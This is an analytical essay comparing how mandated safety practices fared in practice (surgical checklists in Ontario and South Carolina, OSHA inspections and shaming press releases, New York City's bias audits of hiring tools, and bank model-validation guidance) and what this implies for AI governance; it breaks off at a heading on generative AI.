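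Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to Ifakara in Tanzania. They recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients before introducing it and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Few preventive practices have such a visible benefit, and this one spread quickly. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, report that the National Health Service in the United Kingdom began a national programme within weeks, and that almost 6,000 hospitals worldwide came to use the checklist or express interest in it.

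In Ontario, hospitals adopted the surgical checklist under pressure. From July 2010 the province's health ministry required them only to report the share of operations in which staff used a checklist, and it published the figures for each hospital. Of the 101 hospitals that Urbach and colleagues studied, 37 started using a checklist in April 2010 alone, three months before the deadline. They compared 109,341 patients from a three-month period before each hospital's start with 106,370 from a three-month period after it. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. Yet hospitals across the province reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations from July 2010 on.

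Organisers in South Carolina invited every hospital in the state to work through a voluntary twelve-step programme (Harvard Gazette, *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths*), and 14 had completed it by December 2013. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (Haynes and colleagues, 2017) compared those 14 with the state's 44 other hospitals.

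| Hospitals | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|
| Eight pilot hospitals, 2007–2008 | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 101 in Ontario, around each hospital's start | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| 14 in South Carolina that completed the programme, 2010 and 2013 | 3.38% | 2.84% |
| 44 others in South Carolina, 2010 and 2013 | 3.50% | 3.71% |

The South Carolina and Ontario levels are not comparable, because the South Carolina figures cover only patients who stayed in hospital, whereas 61% of the Ontario operations were day surgery. The size of the changes needs explaining.

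### Why the results differ

Ontario's sample was large enough to detect a big effect, but not to reliably detect a small one. The odds of death after the checklist was introduced were 0.91 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. The width of that interval implies that the study had about a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall of a sixth, so it was very unlikely to have missed a halving but could easily have missed a fall of a tenth. If the drop of 0.06 percentage points was real, it amounts to about 64 fewer deaths in three months, which most health ministries would welcome at the low cost of a printed list. The lack of a significant reduction therefore doesn't show that the checklist had no effect.

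The uncertainty in the original study is much larger. Its published rates imply fewer than 60 deaths before the checklist and just over 30 after. At the four hospitals in high-income countries, one of which was in Toronto, they imply about 18 deaths before and 11 after, and that fall (from 0.9% to 0.6%) was not significant either. The two studies therefore hardly conflict on deaths in rich countries, but they do conflict on complications, which fell from 10.3% to 7.1% at the high-income pilot hospitals and barely changed in Ontario. Different methods of measurement may explain part of this gap. Trained data collectors tracked the pilot patients, while the Ontario researchers relied on administrative records, which they acknowledge are an inferior source for complications.

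Low fidelity could account for much of the rest. *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* (The Hospitalist, 2014) reports that Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, doubted the hospitals' claims of full compliance in an editorial on the Ontario results. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39% of operations. Suppose that Ontario's true rate was the same, and that the checklist cuts deaths by 47% (the fall in the pilot hospitals) when a team completes it and has no effect otherwise. Deaths would then fall by about 18%, which is just inside Ontario's confidence interval. Nobody observed the Ontario teams, so this shows only that low fidelity is a possible explanation.

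At the Dutch hospital, the odds of death fell by 77% among patients whose team completed the checklist and did not fall among the others. The checklist cannot be credited with all of that drop, because a team rushing to save a bleeding patient may skip it, and that patient is more likely to die with or without it. Urbach and colleagues suspect the same kind of bias. This bias would arise in any comparison of AI systems that had a full review with systems whose launch was too urgent for one.

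Adherence to the checklist was far from perfect in the pilot hospitals too. Haynes and colleagues tracked six steps, such as timely antibiotics and a sponge count, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57% after the checklist was introduced. Changes in complication rates did not closely match changes in this share. At one hospital the share was 94% before and after, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. At another, no patient received all six steps in either period, and complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. The second hospital did improve on several single steps (timely antibiotics went from 30% to 96%), so "all six" is a crude measure. But at the first hospital the measured steps had almost no room to improve. Team introductions and briefings may have helped there, though the researchers could not measure how often they took place.

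Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew they were being studied, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. Haynes and colleagues found that the results held whether or not a data collector was in the operating room. That rules out the data collector's presence as the cause, but every team still knew about the project.

The pilot hospitals also got much more than a list. Each had a local leader, support from its management, feedback on its own weak points and a visit from the researchers. Ontario required no formal team training, but 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals reported using a special intervention or educational programme to introduce the checklist. If training explains the difference in results, its quality must have mattered, and the study did not measure the quality of training.

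Existing trends are a weak explanation for Ontario's result, because surgery tends to get safer over time and a simple before-and-after comparison should make the checklist look more effective than it is. The same bias could have exaggerated the fall in deaths in the pilot hospitals, although that study lasted less than a year and death rates seldom halve so fast.

The South Carolina study had a comparison group, which helps account for statewide trends, and death rates in the two groups had moved in parallel before the programme. Selection bias is harder to rule out. A hospital whose managers can complete a twelve-step programme may also be improving its nursing and intensive care in the same years, and any hospital that started the programme and gave up is counted among the 44 comparison hospitals. The 14 hospitals that completed it handled about 40% of the state's inpatient surgery, according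 to Becker's ASC Review's *WHO Surgical Safety Checklist reduces postsurgical deaths*, which makes them about twice as large as the others on average. More than a quarter of the widely reported 22% difference between the groups comes from a rise in deaths at the comparison hospitals that was not itself statistically significant.

The checklist probably saves lives where a hospital uses it to change how the team works. PSNet's *Mortality trends after voluntary checklist based surgical safety collaborative*, a note from the US government's patient-safety site, reports that randomised trials have since shown a benefit, while results in ordinary practice remain mixed. The Ontario compliance figures are the most relevant to AI, because a reader who had only those would have concluded that the mandate was a complete success.

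### Inspections at random

Workplace safety inspectors check sites in person, whereas the Ontario ministry collected hospitals' own figures. In California, inspectors chose some of the workplaces in high-injury industries at random. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) used this random selection to compare 409 inspected firms with 409 similar uninspected firms from 1996 to 2006.

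According to a US Department of Labor review of the paper, injuries fell by 9.5% after an inspection, and their cost in workers' compensation claims fell by 26%. Inspected firms did no worse than uninspected ones in sales, employment, credit ratings or survival. The firms had not volunteered for inspection, so willingness to take part does not complicate this result as it does the one from South Carolina.

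The study is slightly weaker than its title suggests. The researchers did not have the list from which inspectors drew the random sample, so they could not compare the listed firms that inspectors visited with those they did not. Instead, they matched each inspected firm with another in the same industry and region. For this reason the Department of Labor rates the evidence as moderate rather than high, though it notes that injury levels and trends in the two groups were similar before the inspections.

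There is some reason to doubt that claims fell simply because inspected firms discouraged workers from filing them. If the number of claims fell by 9.5% and their total cost by 26%, the average cost per claim fell by about 18%. Firms that wanted to hide injuries would find it easiest to hide minor ones, which would have raised the average cost of the remaining claims.

Federal inspections outside California have had roughly similar effects. One analysis compared workplaces just above and just below the regulator's cutoff for planning an inspection, and estimated that an inspection cut the rate of more serious injuries by about 20%. The effect was clearest in manufacturing and hard to detect in other industries.

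So inspection made workplaces safer by a tenth or a fifth, a worthwhile gain but much smaller than the halving in the pilot hospitals. Inspection also reaches few firms. In 2016 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts carried out 75,000 inspections for 8 million workplaces, a rate of less than one per workplace per century.

### Press releases about violations

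OSHA found a cheaper way to reach the others. In May 2009 its headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection exceeded $40,000 in most regions or $45,000 in the rest. A few offices already did this. In April 2009, for example, inspectors fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275, and the local newspaper reported the plant's missing guardrails and makeshift wiring the same day.

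*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used the cutoff as a natural experiment. A workplace with a penalty of $41,000 is probably much like one with a penalty of $39,000, but only the first is likely to make the news. OSHA had not disclosed the cutoff, so employers could not respond to the policy before they read about it. Johnson then looked at what inspectors later found at other nearby workplaces in the same sector.

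Within five kilometres, a press release led to 1.7 fewer violations per workplace, a fall of 73%. The effect weakened with distance. Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020) reports a fall of about 36% within ten kilometres and about 30% within fifty. Other research had found that a workplace has 28% to 48% fewer violations after its own inspection, so a press release about a neighbour's fine apparently reduced violations more than an inspection did, at least at close range.

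Newspapers reported Johnson's estimate that one press release achieves as much as 210 further inspections. That number is much less certain than the existence of an effect, because it depends heavily on how far the effect reaches. In an earlier version of the paper, Johnson (2017) estimated "at least 40". In slides, Johnson (2022) states that workplaces within 50 kilometres improve 75% as much as if OSHA had inspected each of them, so 210 inspections correspond to about 280 workplaces. Most of those workplaces are probably 30 or 40 kilometres away, so a modest error in the effect at that distance would change the total a great deal.

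Recorded violations can also fall without any workplace improving, because inspectors can count violations only where they go. If a press release prompts worried workers at well-run firms to call OSHA, inspectors will visit better workplaces than before and find fewer violations. Johnson partly addresses this problem by also looking at inspections triggered by serious accidents, since employers can hardly conceal a death. OSHA carried out fewer of these inspections at nearby workplaces after a press release.

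For other fields, the most useful finding in the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) is that workplaces improved where unions were strong, whether or not their own staff belonged to one, but showed no improvement where unions were weak. The effects were also larger where local newspapers were strong. Johnson concludes that employers improved to avoid trouble with their own workers, who could use the publicity to demand safer conditions. On this account, publicity works by informing people who are at risk and have some leverage over the employer.

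The poultry plant's neighbours reacted to what happened there because it was a comparable organisation and they could picture the same happening to themselves. They did not copy the plant, and no inspector had visited them, so their reaction was neither pure imitation nor a response to pure coercion.

### Early and late adopters

The classic study of imitation concerns city governments. In the late nineteenth century, American politicians commonly gave city jobs to their supporters. Civil service reform replaced this with hiring by examination and protected employees from being fired for political reasons. Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker's *Institutional sources of change in the formal structure of organizations* (1983) traced the reform's spread between 1880 and 1935. According to AcaWiki's summary, their data covered 74 cities in three states that required the reform and 93 cities in states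 that did not.

Cities adopted the reform quickly and almost universally where the state required it. Elsewhere adoption was gradual, and the reasons for it seemed to change. The first cities to adopt had an apparent need for the reform, such as large cities and those with many immigrants. Over time, these characteristics no longer predicted which cities would adopt next. Tolbert and Zucker inferred that a proper city was by then expected to have the reform, and that later cities adopted it for legitimacy.

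Their inference is plausible but indirect, because they did not observe any city copying another. If need drives adoption, the neediest cities adopt first. The remaining cities then differ less in need, so need predicts adoption less well even if no city copies another. In a recent analysis of more than 1,000 municipal governments, cities with early firefighters' organisations were significantly more likely to adopt the reform. Firefighters wanted secure jobs and campaigned for them; in Salem, Oregon, they dropped leaflets over the whole city in 1932. The reform may therefore have spread partly because firefighters organised in many cities and wanted the same thing in each, rather than because cities imitated each other. Staff who specialise in responsible AI may play a similar role, since they too benefit when employers create formal programmes.

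*Customization Or Conformity* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997) examined when more than 2,700 American hospitals adopted total quality management and what version they adopted. Total quality management is a set of methods for improving work through data and staff teams. Early adopters tailored the methods to their own needs and became more efficient, while later adopters took the standard version and gained legitimacy from it.

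The same idea fails a small test in the Ontario data. Urbach and colleagues expected early adopters of the checklist to be more enthusiastic, but found that they gained no more from it than later adopters. This is a weak test, since all the hospitals started within 27 months of each other and many of the early ones probably knew that the reporting rule was coming. A checklist also leaves less to customise than a management system does. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the first organisations to adopt a practice do it better.

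### Learning from accidents

*Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) studied accidents and lesser incidents at American airlines between 1983 and 1997, and treated a later fall in an airline's rate of these events as a sign of learning. Airlines learned more when their past errors had varied causes than when the causes were alike. The researchers' explanation is that people tend to settle for a simple answer, such as blaming the pilot, when errors are similar, but have to search more deeply when the causes vary. This benefit applied mainly to specialist airlines. Generalists learned more from other airlines' experience and from general improvements in technology.

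In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) studied organisations that launch rockets into orbit and found that they learned more from failed launches than from successful ones. Lessons from both faded over time, but those from failure faded more slowly.

An organisation that has an unusually bad year for accidents will probably have a better one next, even if it learns nothing. This regression to the mean could make accidents look more instructive than they are, but it does not so easily explain why accidents with varied causes should help more than accidents with uniform ones. Both studies also measured failures, not practices, which is a larger limitation for the question of adoption. They support the view that organisations become safer after accidents, but do not show whether they did so by adopting new procedures, retraining staff or simply taking more care for a while.

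### Predictions for AI practices

If AI safety practices turn out like surgical checklists, a law that requires deployers to report their own use of a practice will soon produce figures near 100%, and those figures will do little to predict harm. To check them, someone would have to observe the work itself, for instance by sampling a deployer's human reviews and timing how long each reviewer had the file open.

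Inspection should work better, even at firms that never wanted the practice. The workplace studies suggest that it reduces harm at inspected firms by perhaps 10% to 20%, so most of the harm would remain even under a mandate. That estimate may be too high for AI, because an inspector can see that a machine is missing a guardrail but has to test a model to find out whether it is biased or unreliable.

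Publicity about one company's failure should influence its close competitors most, and only where affected people can put pressure on them. This condition is often missing in AI. A rejected loan applicant, for example, may not know that a model was involved. Johnson's findings therefore suggest that companies would respond more to failures that customers or staff can see, such as a chatbot's wrong answers, than to errors in a hidden score.

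If AI governance programmes follow the same pattern as hospital quality programmes, early ones will differ from firm to firm, and later ones will resemble each other and the published standards. Researchers could easily test this by comparing the programmes' documents. The accident studies imply that a company whose AI incidents all look alike will tend to settle for a narrow fix, such as a reminder to staff, and that the effect of any single incident will fade.

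The main limit of the comparison is that harm from AI is harder to count. Surgeons know how many patients they operate on and how many die within 30 days, but few deployers could say how many of their system's decisions harmed someone. Even with perfect records, AI incidents may be too rare for a study like Levine's. Suppose that 8% of firms have an incident in a year, as in McKinsey's survey, and that inspection lowers this by a tenth, to 7.2%. Detecting the difference would take about 17,000 inspected firms and as many uninspected ones. Levine's California study needed only 409 pairs of firms because it followed them for years in industries where injuries were common.

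AI systems also change faster than operating rooms, so a test written for one version of a model may miss the errors of the next, whereas a sponge count guards against the same mistake every year. The hospitals and factories in these studies had long-standing regulators, trained professions and agreement on what counts as an injury, which helped new practices take hold. Many organisations that deploy AI have none of these, so the same policy would probably have a smaller effect for them than the studies measured in surgery and manufacturing.

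## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission a bias audit every year. The city enacted it in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). Few employers have published an audit, and outsiders usually cannot tell whether the others are breaking the law. By contrast, nearly every hospital in Ontario reported using the surgical checklist once the province asked.

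### What the law requires

The law firm DLA Piper sets out the employer's duties in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The employer must hire an independent auditor each year to test whether the tool's results differ by sex, race or ethnicity, and must post a summary on its website. It must also tell candidates in the city that it will use the tool, which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses, and how to request an alternative. Wright and colleagues point out that the employer can refuse such a request unless another law, such as one on disability, requires it to agree, so many candidates can be sure of avoiding the tool only by not applying.

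The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a "simplified output", such as a score or a recommendation. The output must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion (quoted in Gibson Dunn, 2023). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

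Suppose applicants to two employers see the same online form, and both employers rent the same software to score them from 1 to 10. The first employer interviews everyone who scores above 7, so it needs an audit. The second doesn't need one, because it gives the score 30% of the weight, less than the 40% it gives work experience.

Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation lasting a year costs at most $547,500. The real maximum is unclear, because the law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job posting. All the duties fall on employers, although most rent their tools from vendors. Wright and colleagues explain that the city has power over employers within its borders but not over software companies based elsewhere.

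Enforcement depends mainly on complaints, and rejected candidates cannot sue under this law. Wright and colleagues also write that the law gives the DCWP no power to investigate proactively. But in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, which performs these bias audits, report that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the DCWP rarely uses it. The department can at least read employers' websites without waiting for a complaint, and has done so.

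### The impact ratio

The main measure in a bias audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 400 men and 300 women apply, and the tool advances 120 men and 66 women, the selection rates are 30% and 22%. The impact ratio for women is 22/30, or 0.73. American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a convention called the four-fifths rule.

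A ratio above or below 0.8 does not establish whether a tool discriminates. If the tool in the example favoured neither sex, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Chance affects the ratios of small groups much more. If a tool advances 30% of every group in the long run, a group of 30 applicants will still have a ratio below 0.8 about 28% of the time.

Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the ratio but sets no passing score. An employer with a ratio of 0.73, or even 0.3, can keep using the tool under this law. Other discrimination laws still apply, and a published ratio of 0.3 could help a rejected candidate sue. Employers with the worst results therefore have the strongest reason not to publish. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may advise some clients that ignoring Local Law 144 is less risky than complying.

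For tools that give scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. Few employers would interview half of their applicants, and the impact ratio can be quite different at a stricter cutoff. Suppose that equal numbers of men and women apply, and that women score a fifth of a standard deviation lower on average, with the same bell-shaped spread. The impact ratio is then about 0.85 at the median, which is the figure the published audit would show, but about 0.70 if the employer interviews only the top 10%.

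### Null compliance

Four months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for audits as a job seeker might. The students searched the websites of 391 employers, most of which had recently hired Cornell University graduates, and spent up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

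The students found no posted audit for about 95% of employers, but this does not show that all of those employers broke the law. Some may have had no automated tool, or may have decided that their tool fell outside the law's definition. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, or have sent their notices by email. Others may have been unaware of the law, hidden an unfavourable audit, or posted one where the students did not find it. Only some of these explanations involve a violation, and an outsider cannot tell which applies. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that the public cannot tell whether an employer complied, not that the employer partly complied.

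The compliance rate depends on how many employers had a tool that the law covers. If 10% of the 267 employers did, about 27 needed an audit and 14 had posted one, a rate of 52%. If half did, the rate was 10%. Both figures assume that the students found every posted audit and that no employer posted an audit it did not need.

Researchers sometimes overlook this distinction when they cite the result. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) describes the finding as 5% of "covered employers", although nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

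Of 26 employers that replied to follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. This is only weak evidence that employers were not breaking the law, because one that knew it was in violation had little reason to answer. One of the other three had stopped using such hiring tools for jobs in New York City in order to comply, but still used them elsewhere. A law that requires a safety practice can therefore lead a deployer to give up the tool instead, and whether candidates benefit depends on what replaces it.

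There is more direct evidence that some employers withheld audits. *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024), a companion study, draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners and concludes that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime. According to Wright and colleagues, several auditors in those interviews said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. Another employer posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas and later removed it. The employer may have stopped using the tool, so this case isn't clear evidence of withholding.

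### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations, including some vendors. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies used applicant-tracking software, but such software does not necessarily score applicants, so these figures do not show that nearly all of the companies broke the law.

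In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. In the earlier study, only nine of 386 ratios (2.3%) were below that line, but this is a share of ratios, not of audits. A full audit can contain 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and fourteen for combinations of the two. If each independently had a 2.3% chance of being low, about 41% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. The samples also differ, so the remaining gap is not surprising.

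Employers evidently publish some unfavourable results, but none of the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparing candidates by sex alone. Vendors may have adjusted their tools to avoid a gap between men and women, or employers may have withheld the audits that showed one.

Missing information makes the ratios less certain than they look. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change each ratio. Suppose another 100 people applied in the example above without stating their sex. If all were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 66/400, or 16.5%. If the tool advanced them all, the rate would be 166/400, or 41.5%. With the men's rate still at 30%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.55 to 1.38.

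In the actual audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under this extreme assumption. When the researchers instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. The second assumption seems more realistic, though people who decline to state their race may well differ from those who do.

The law also allows an auditor to use "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports used it. In some of these reports, the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random. Random scores tend to give every group a ratio near 1, however biased the tool is. An auditor can also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer may post an audit that covers few or none of its own applicants. Reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington,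 seem to include results from the same analyses.

Some employers evidently did not keep up their audits. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for 13 of 25 reports from 2023. The other audits may have lapsed, but some employers may have stopped using the tool, and an audit from late 2023 was not yet due for renewal when the search ended.

Even a careful audit may examine too little of the hiring process. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules do not specify whether an audit must cover the tool alone or the whole decision around it. In Galdón-Clavell's study of a public employment agency in Barcelona, staff used a vendor's search platform to find candidates and then chose the shortlists themselves. Across about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies, men and women did about equally well overall, but the ratio for women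 at the shortlisting stage was 0.786 for jobs with mid-range salaries. The platform, the staff who chose the search terms or the staff who made the final selection could each have caused this, and an audit of the platform alone would have covered only the first.

### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published Audit Report 2024-N-6 on the DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller concluded that the department had not designed or implemented an effective system, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

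The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies. DLA Piper reports that the department found one issue of non-compliance, whereas the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential issues in the same set. Timko and Schmidt explain that the potential issues concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. One company could account for several issues, so 17 issues does not mean that more than half of the companies were in violation. But the department clearly missed many potential issues. It had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when it judged possible violations.

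The choice of companies was also a problem. The department took them from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with published audits. Its review therefore covered employers that had at least tried to comply, and could not have found one that used a covered tool and published nothing.

The department was supposed to find those employers through complaints, but it received very few. The Comptroller's auditors tested the city's 311 hotline with calls about hiring tools, and DLA Piper reports that 75% of these never reached the DCWP. Timko and Schmidt add that one test caller was advised to complain to the employer. Better call handling would help only partly, because candidates who don't know that software scored their applications can't complain about it.

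The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Given how few complaints it received and which companies it reviewed, it was unlikely to see such evidence even if violations were common. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, get technical help with reviews and check whether employers renew their audits. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found.

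### Enforcement in late 2026

The department has since become more aggressive in general. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became its commissioner in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes hidden fees and subscription traps as the department's first priorities. In October Levine set out an AI strategy that stressed enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

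A month later, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reported that the department had gained money, staff and a research and analytics division. The law firm says algorithmic decision-making is among the department's early concerns, and advises companies to list the automated tools they use in employment decisions.

This makes enforcement of Local Law 144 more likely, but there is little sign of it yet. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in June 2025, and no fine under the law seems to have become public by early December 2026. Law firms have predicted stricter enforcement since at least January, and they sell advice to companies that fear it. The present compliance rate is unknown because the most thorough count of published audits ended in November 2024.

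The same department obtains substantial results under other laws. In 2025, before the new commissioner took over, its labour office had 13 investigators. According to DCWP's *Worker Protection Metrics*, the department received 2,494 complaints from workers that year and opened 477 investigations, and its settlements and orders came to $44.4 million in restitution. About $39 million of this came under the Fair Workweek laws, which cover matters such as scheduling and dismissals in fast food and retail and drew only 264 complaints. The tables have no separate line for Local Law 144, but there may still have been cases, since another part of the department may handle them.

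The department's record suggests that it can enforce a mandate when the people affected can see the violation. Fast-food workers know when a manager has cancelled their shift and can describe it to an investigator, but rejected applicants seldom know what score they received or how much it affected the decision.

### Whether the mandate failed

More than a year after the law took effect, researchers could find audits from only 31 organisations in a city full of large employers. Many of those audits revealed little about how the tools treated applicants. One possible reading is that mandates do not work for AI safety practices.

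The other reading is that this mandate gave employers wide discretion and almost no risk of being caught if they did not comply. Ontario's health ministry knew which hospitals performed surgery, so a hospital that reported nothing would have stood out. New York has no list of employers with covered tools, and each employer decides for itself whether its tools are covered. The city also had nothing like California's workplace inspections, which reduced injuries even at firms that had not volunteered.

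The law gives employers only a weak incentive to comply. If an employer has a 1% chance of receiving the maximum fine for one violation lasting a year, the expected cost of ignoring the law is $5,475. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 could lead to a much more expensive discrimination suit. An employer that cared only about money might well choose not to publish, so we would expect low publication rates here even if well-enforced mandates usually work.

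I think the second reading explains the small number of audits better. The law also had some effect, since most of the 116 audits would probably not be public without it. But stricter enforcement would not change what the audits measure. If every covered employer posted an audit based on random scores or on other companies' applicants, job seekers would be no better informed despite full adoption, an outcome known as means-ends decoupling. No study has compared hiring before and after the law, so its effect on discrimination is unknown.

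Other states have taken different approaches from New York City's. According to the Washington Legal Foundation, Connecticut based parts of a law that takes effect in October 2027 on rules such as New York's, but the law requires notices and no bias audit. Illinois has prohibited AI with discriminatory effects in employment decisions since January 2026, and it also requires notice. The Illinois prohibition makes employers responsible for the result, so they gain nothing from a meaningless audit, but someone still has to detect the discrimination.

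Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and that the agency keep all audits in one public place. The audits would then be easy to find, but an employer could still decide that its tool was exempt. To check those decisions, the city could pick 100 large employers at random and ask each which tools it uses and how much weight it gives their scores. If they all answered truthfully, the city could estimate the share of large employers using a covered tool without an audit to within about ten percentage points. Other employers would also learn that publishing nothing no longer protects them from scrutiny. If most of those with covered tools still published nothing, the case against mandates would be much stronger.

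## Model validation in banks under supervision

Unlike the agency that enforces New York City's bias audits, bank supervisors know which organisations they oversee, can demand internal documents from them, and visit them on a schedule. US law generally requires a full on-site examination every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. Safety inspectors visit the average workplace far less often. So if a requirement can make organisations carry out a safety practice faithfully, it should do so in banking.

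### One credit model under the 2011 guidance

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model validation and the controls around it. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The guidance defines a model as a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The agencies were concerned that a model may contain errors, or that staff may use a sound model for the wrong purpose.

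Suppose a bank builds a model to estimate the chance that a personal loan applicant will default within a year. The developers first enter it in the bank's inventory, which lists models in use, under development and recently retired. Before launch, a validator who did not build the model and has no stake in whether it passes examines its design and data. She notices that the developers used only loans from years of low unemployment, so the model may underestimate defaults in a recession. The bank could add a safety margin to every estimate or limit the model to small loans.

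After launch, the bank monitors how staff use the model. If the car-loan department starts using it too, someone has to verify that it works for car loans. The bank also compares predictions with outcomes. Suppose the model predicted that 150 of 5,000 borrowers would default in the first year, and 195 did. If defaults were independent of each other, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. But one factory closure can cause many borrowers to default at once, so the validator would also check whether the local economy had changed. At least once a year, the bank reviews whether the model still works and whether the existing checks are sufficient. The same steps apply to models bought from vendors.

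The agencies called their guiding principle "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limits and get it changed. It depends on the validators' incentives, competence and influence. Validators have the wrong incentive if their bonuses rise with the number of loans, and even good analysis has no influence if the head of lending can overrule it.

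### How examiners enforce guidance

SR 11-7 is guidance rather than a law like Local Law 144, so its force came from bank examinations. An examiner would typically ask for the inventory, pick some important models, read their validation reports and check whether the bank had fixed the problems its own validators found. If the work was poor, the examiner could issue a "matter requiring attention", a finding that the bank has to answer with a plan and a deadline. A bank that left such findings open risked a lower supervisory rating, which can hold up a merger, and eventually a formal order. The legal ground for an order would be unsafe or unsound banking, and the guidance described what sound banking looks like.

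Bank examination avoids some of the problems in the earlier cases. The Ontario health ministry relied on the hospitals' own figures, while a bank examiner can read the validation report and question the person who wrote it. The OCC also funds its work by charging banks fees, whereas New York's enforcement agency depends on the city budget. But examination findings are confidential, so outsiders cannot see which banks received one about validation, and researchers know much less about compliance with SR 11-7 than about hospital checklists.

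### The 2026 revision

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, replaced SR 11-7. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the main ideas but loosens most of the specifics.

| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All, in proportion to size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
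| Inventory | Banks "should maintain" one | "Common industry practice" |
| Review | At least once a year | Frequency varies with the model |
| Model risk | Adverse consequences, including damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| Generative AI and agents | Not mentioned | Outside the scope |

The agencies also stated that non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". However, a footnote says they can still act where poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. The footnote also cites the agencies' 2021 regulations, which already contained much the same principle as the new statement. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) interprets the text the same way, with criticism possible only where there is such a link. An examiner who finds that nobody has validated a bank's loan model now has to argue that the omission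 endangers the bank.

The narrower definition of model risk could matter more to customers. A credit model that wrongly rejects reliable borrowers from one ethnic group may cost the bank very little. Laws against discrimination in lending still apply, but the agencies no longer describe such harm as part of model risk unless it has financial consequences, presumably for the bank. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models, including an appendix on compliance issues, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

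### Generative AI and agents

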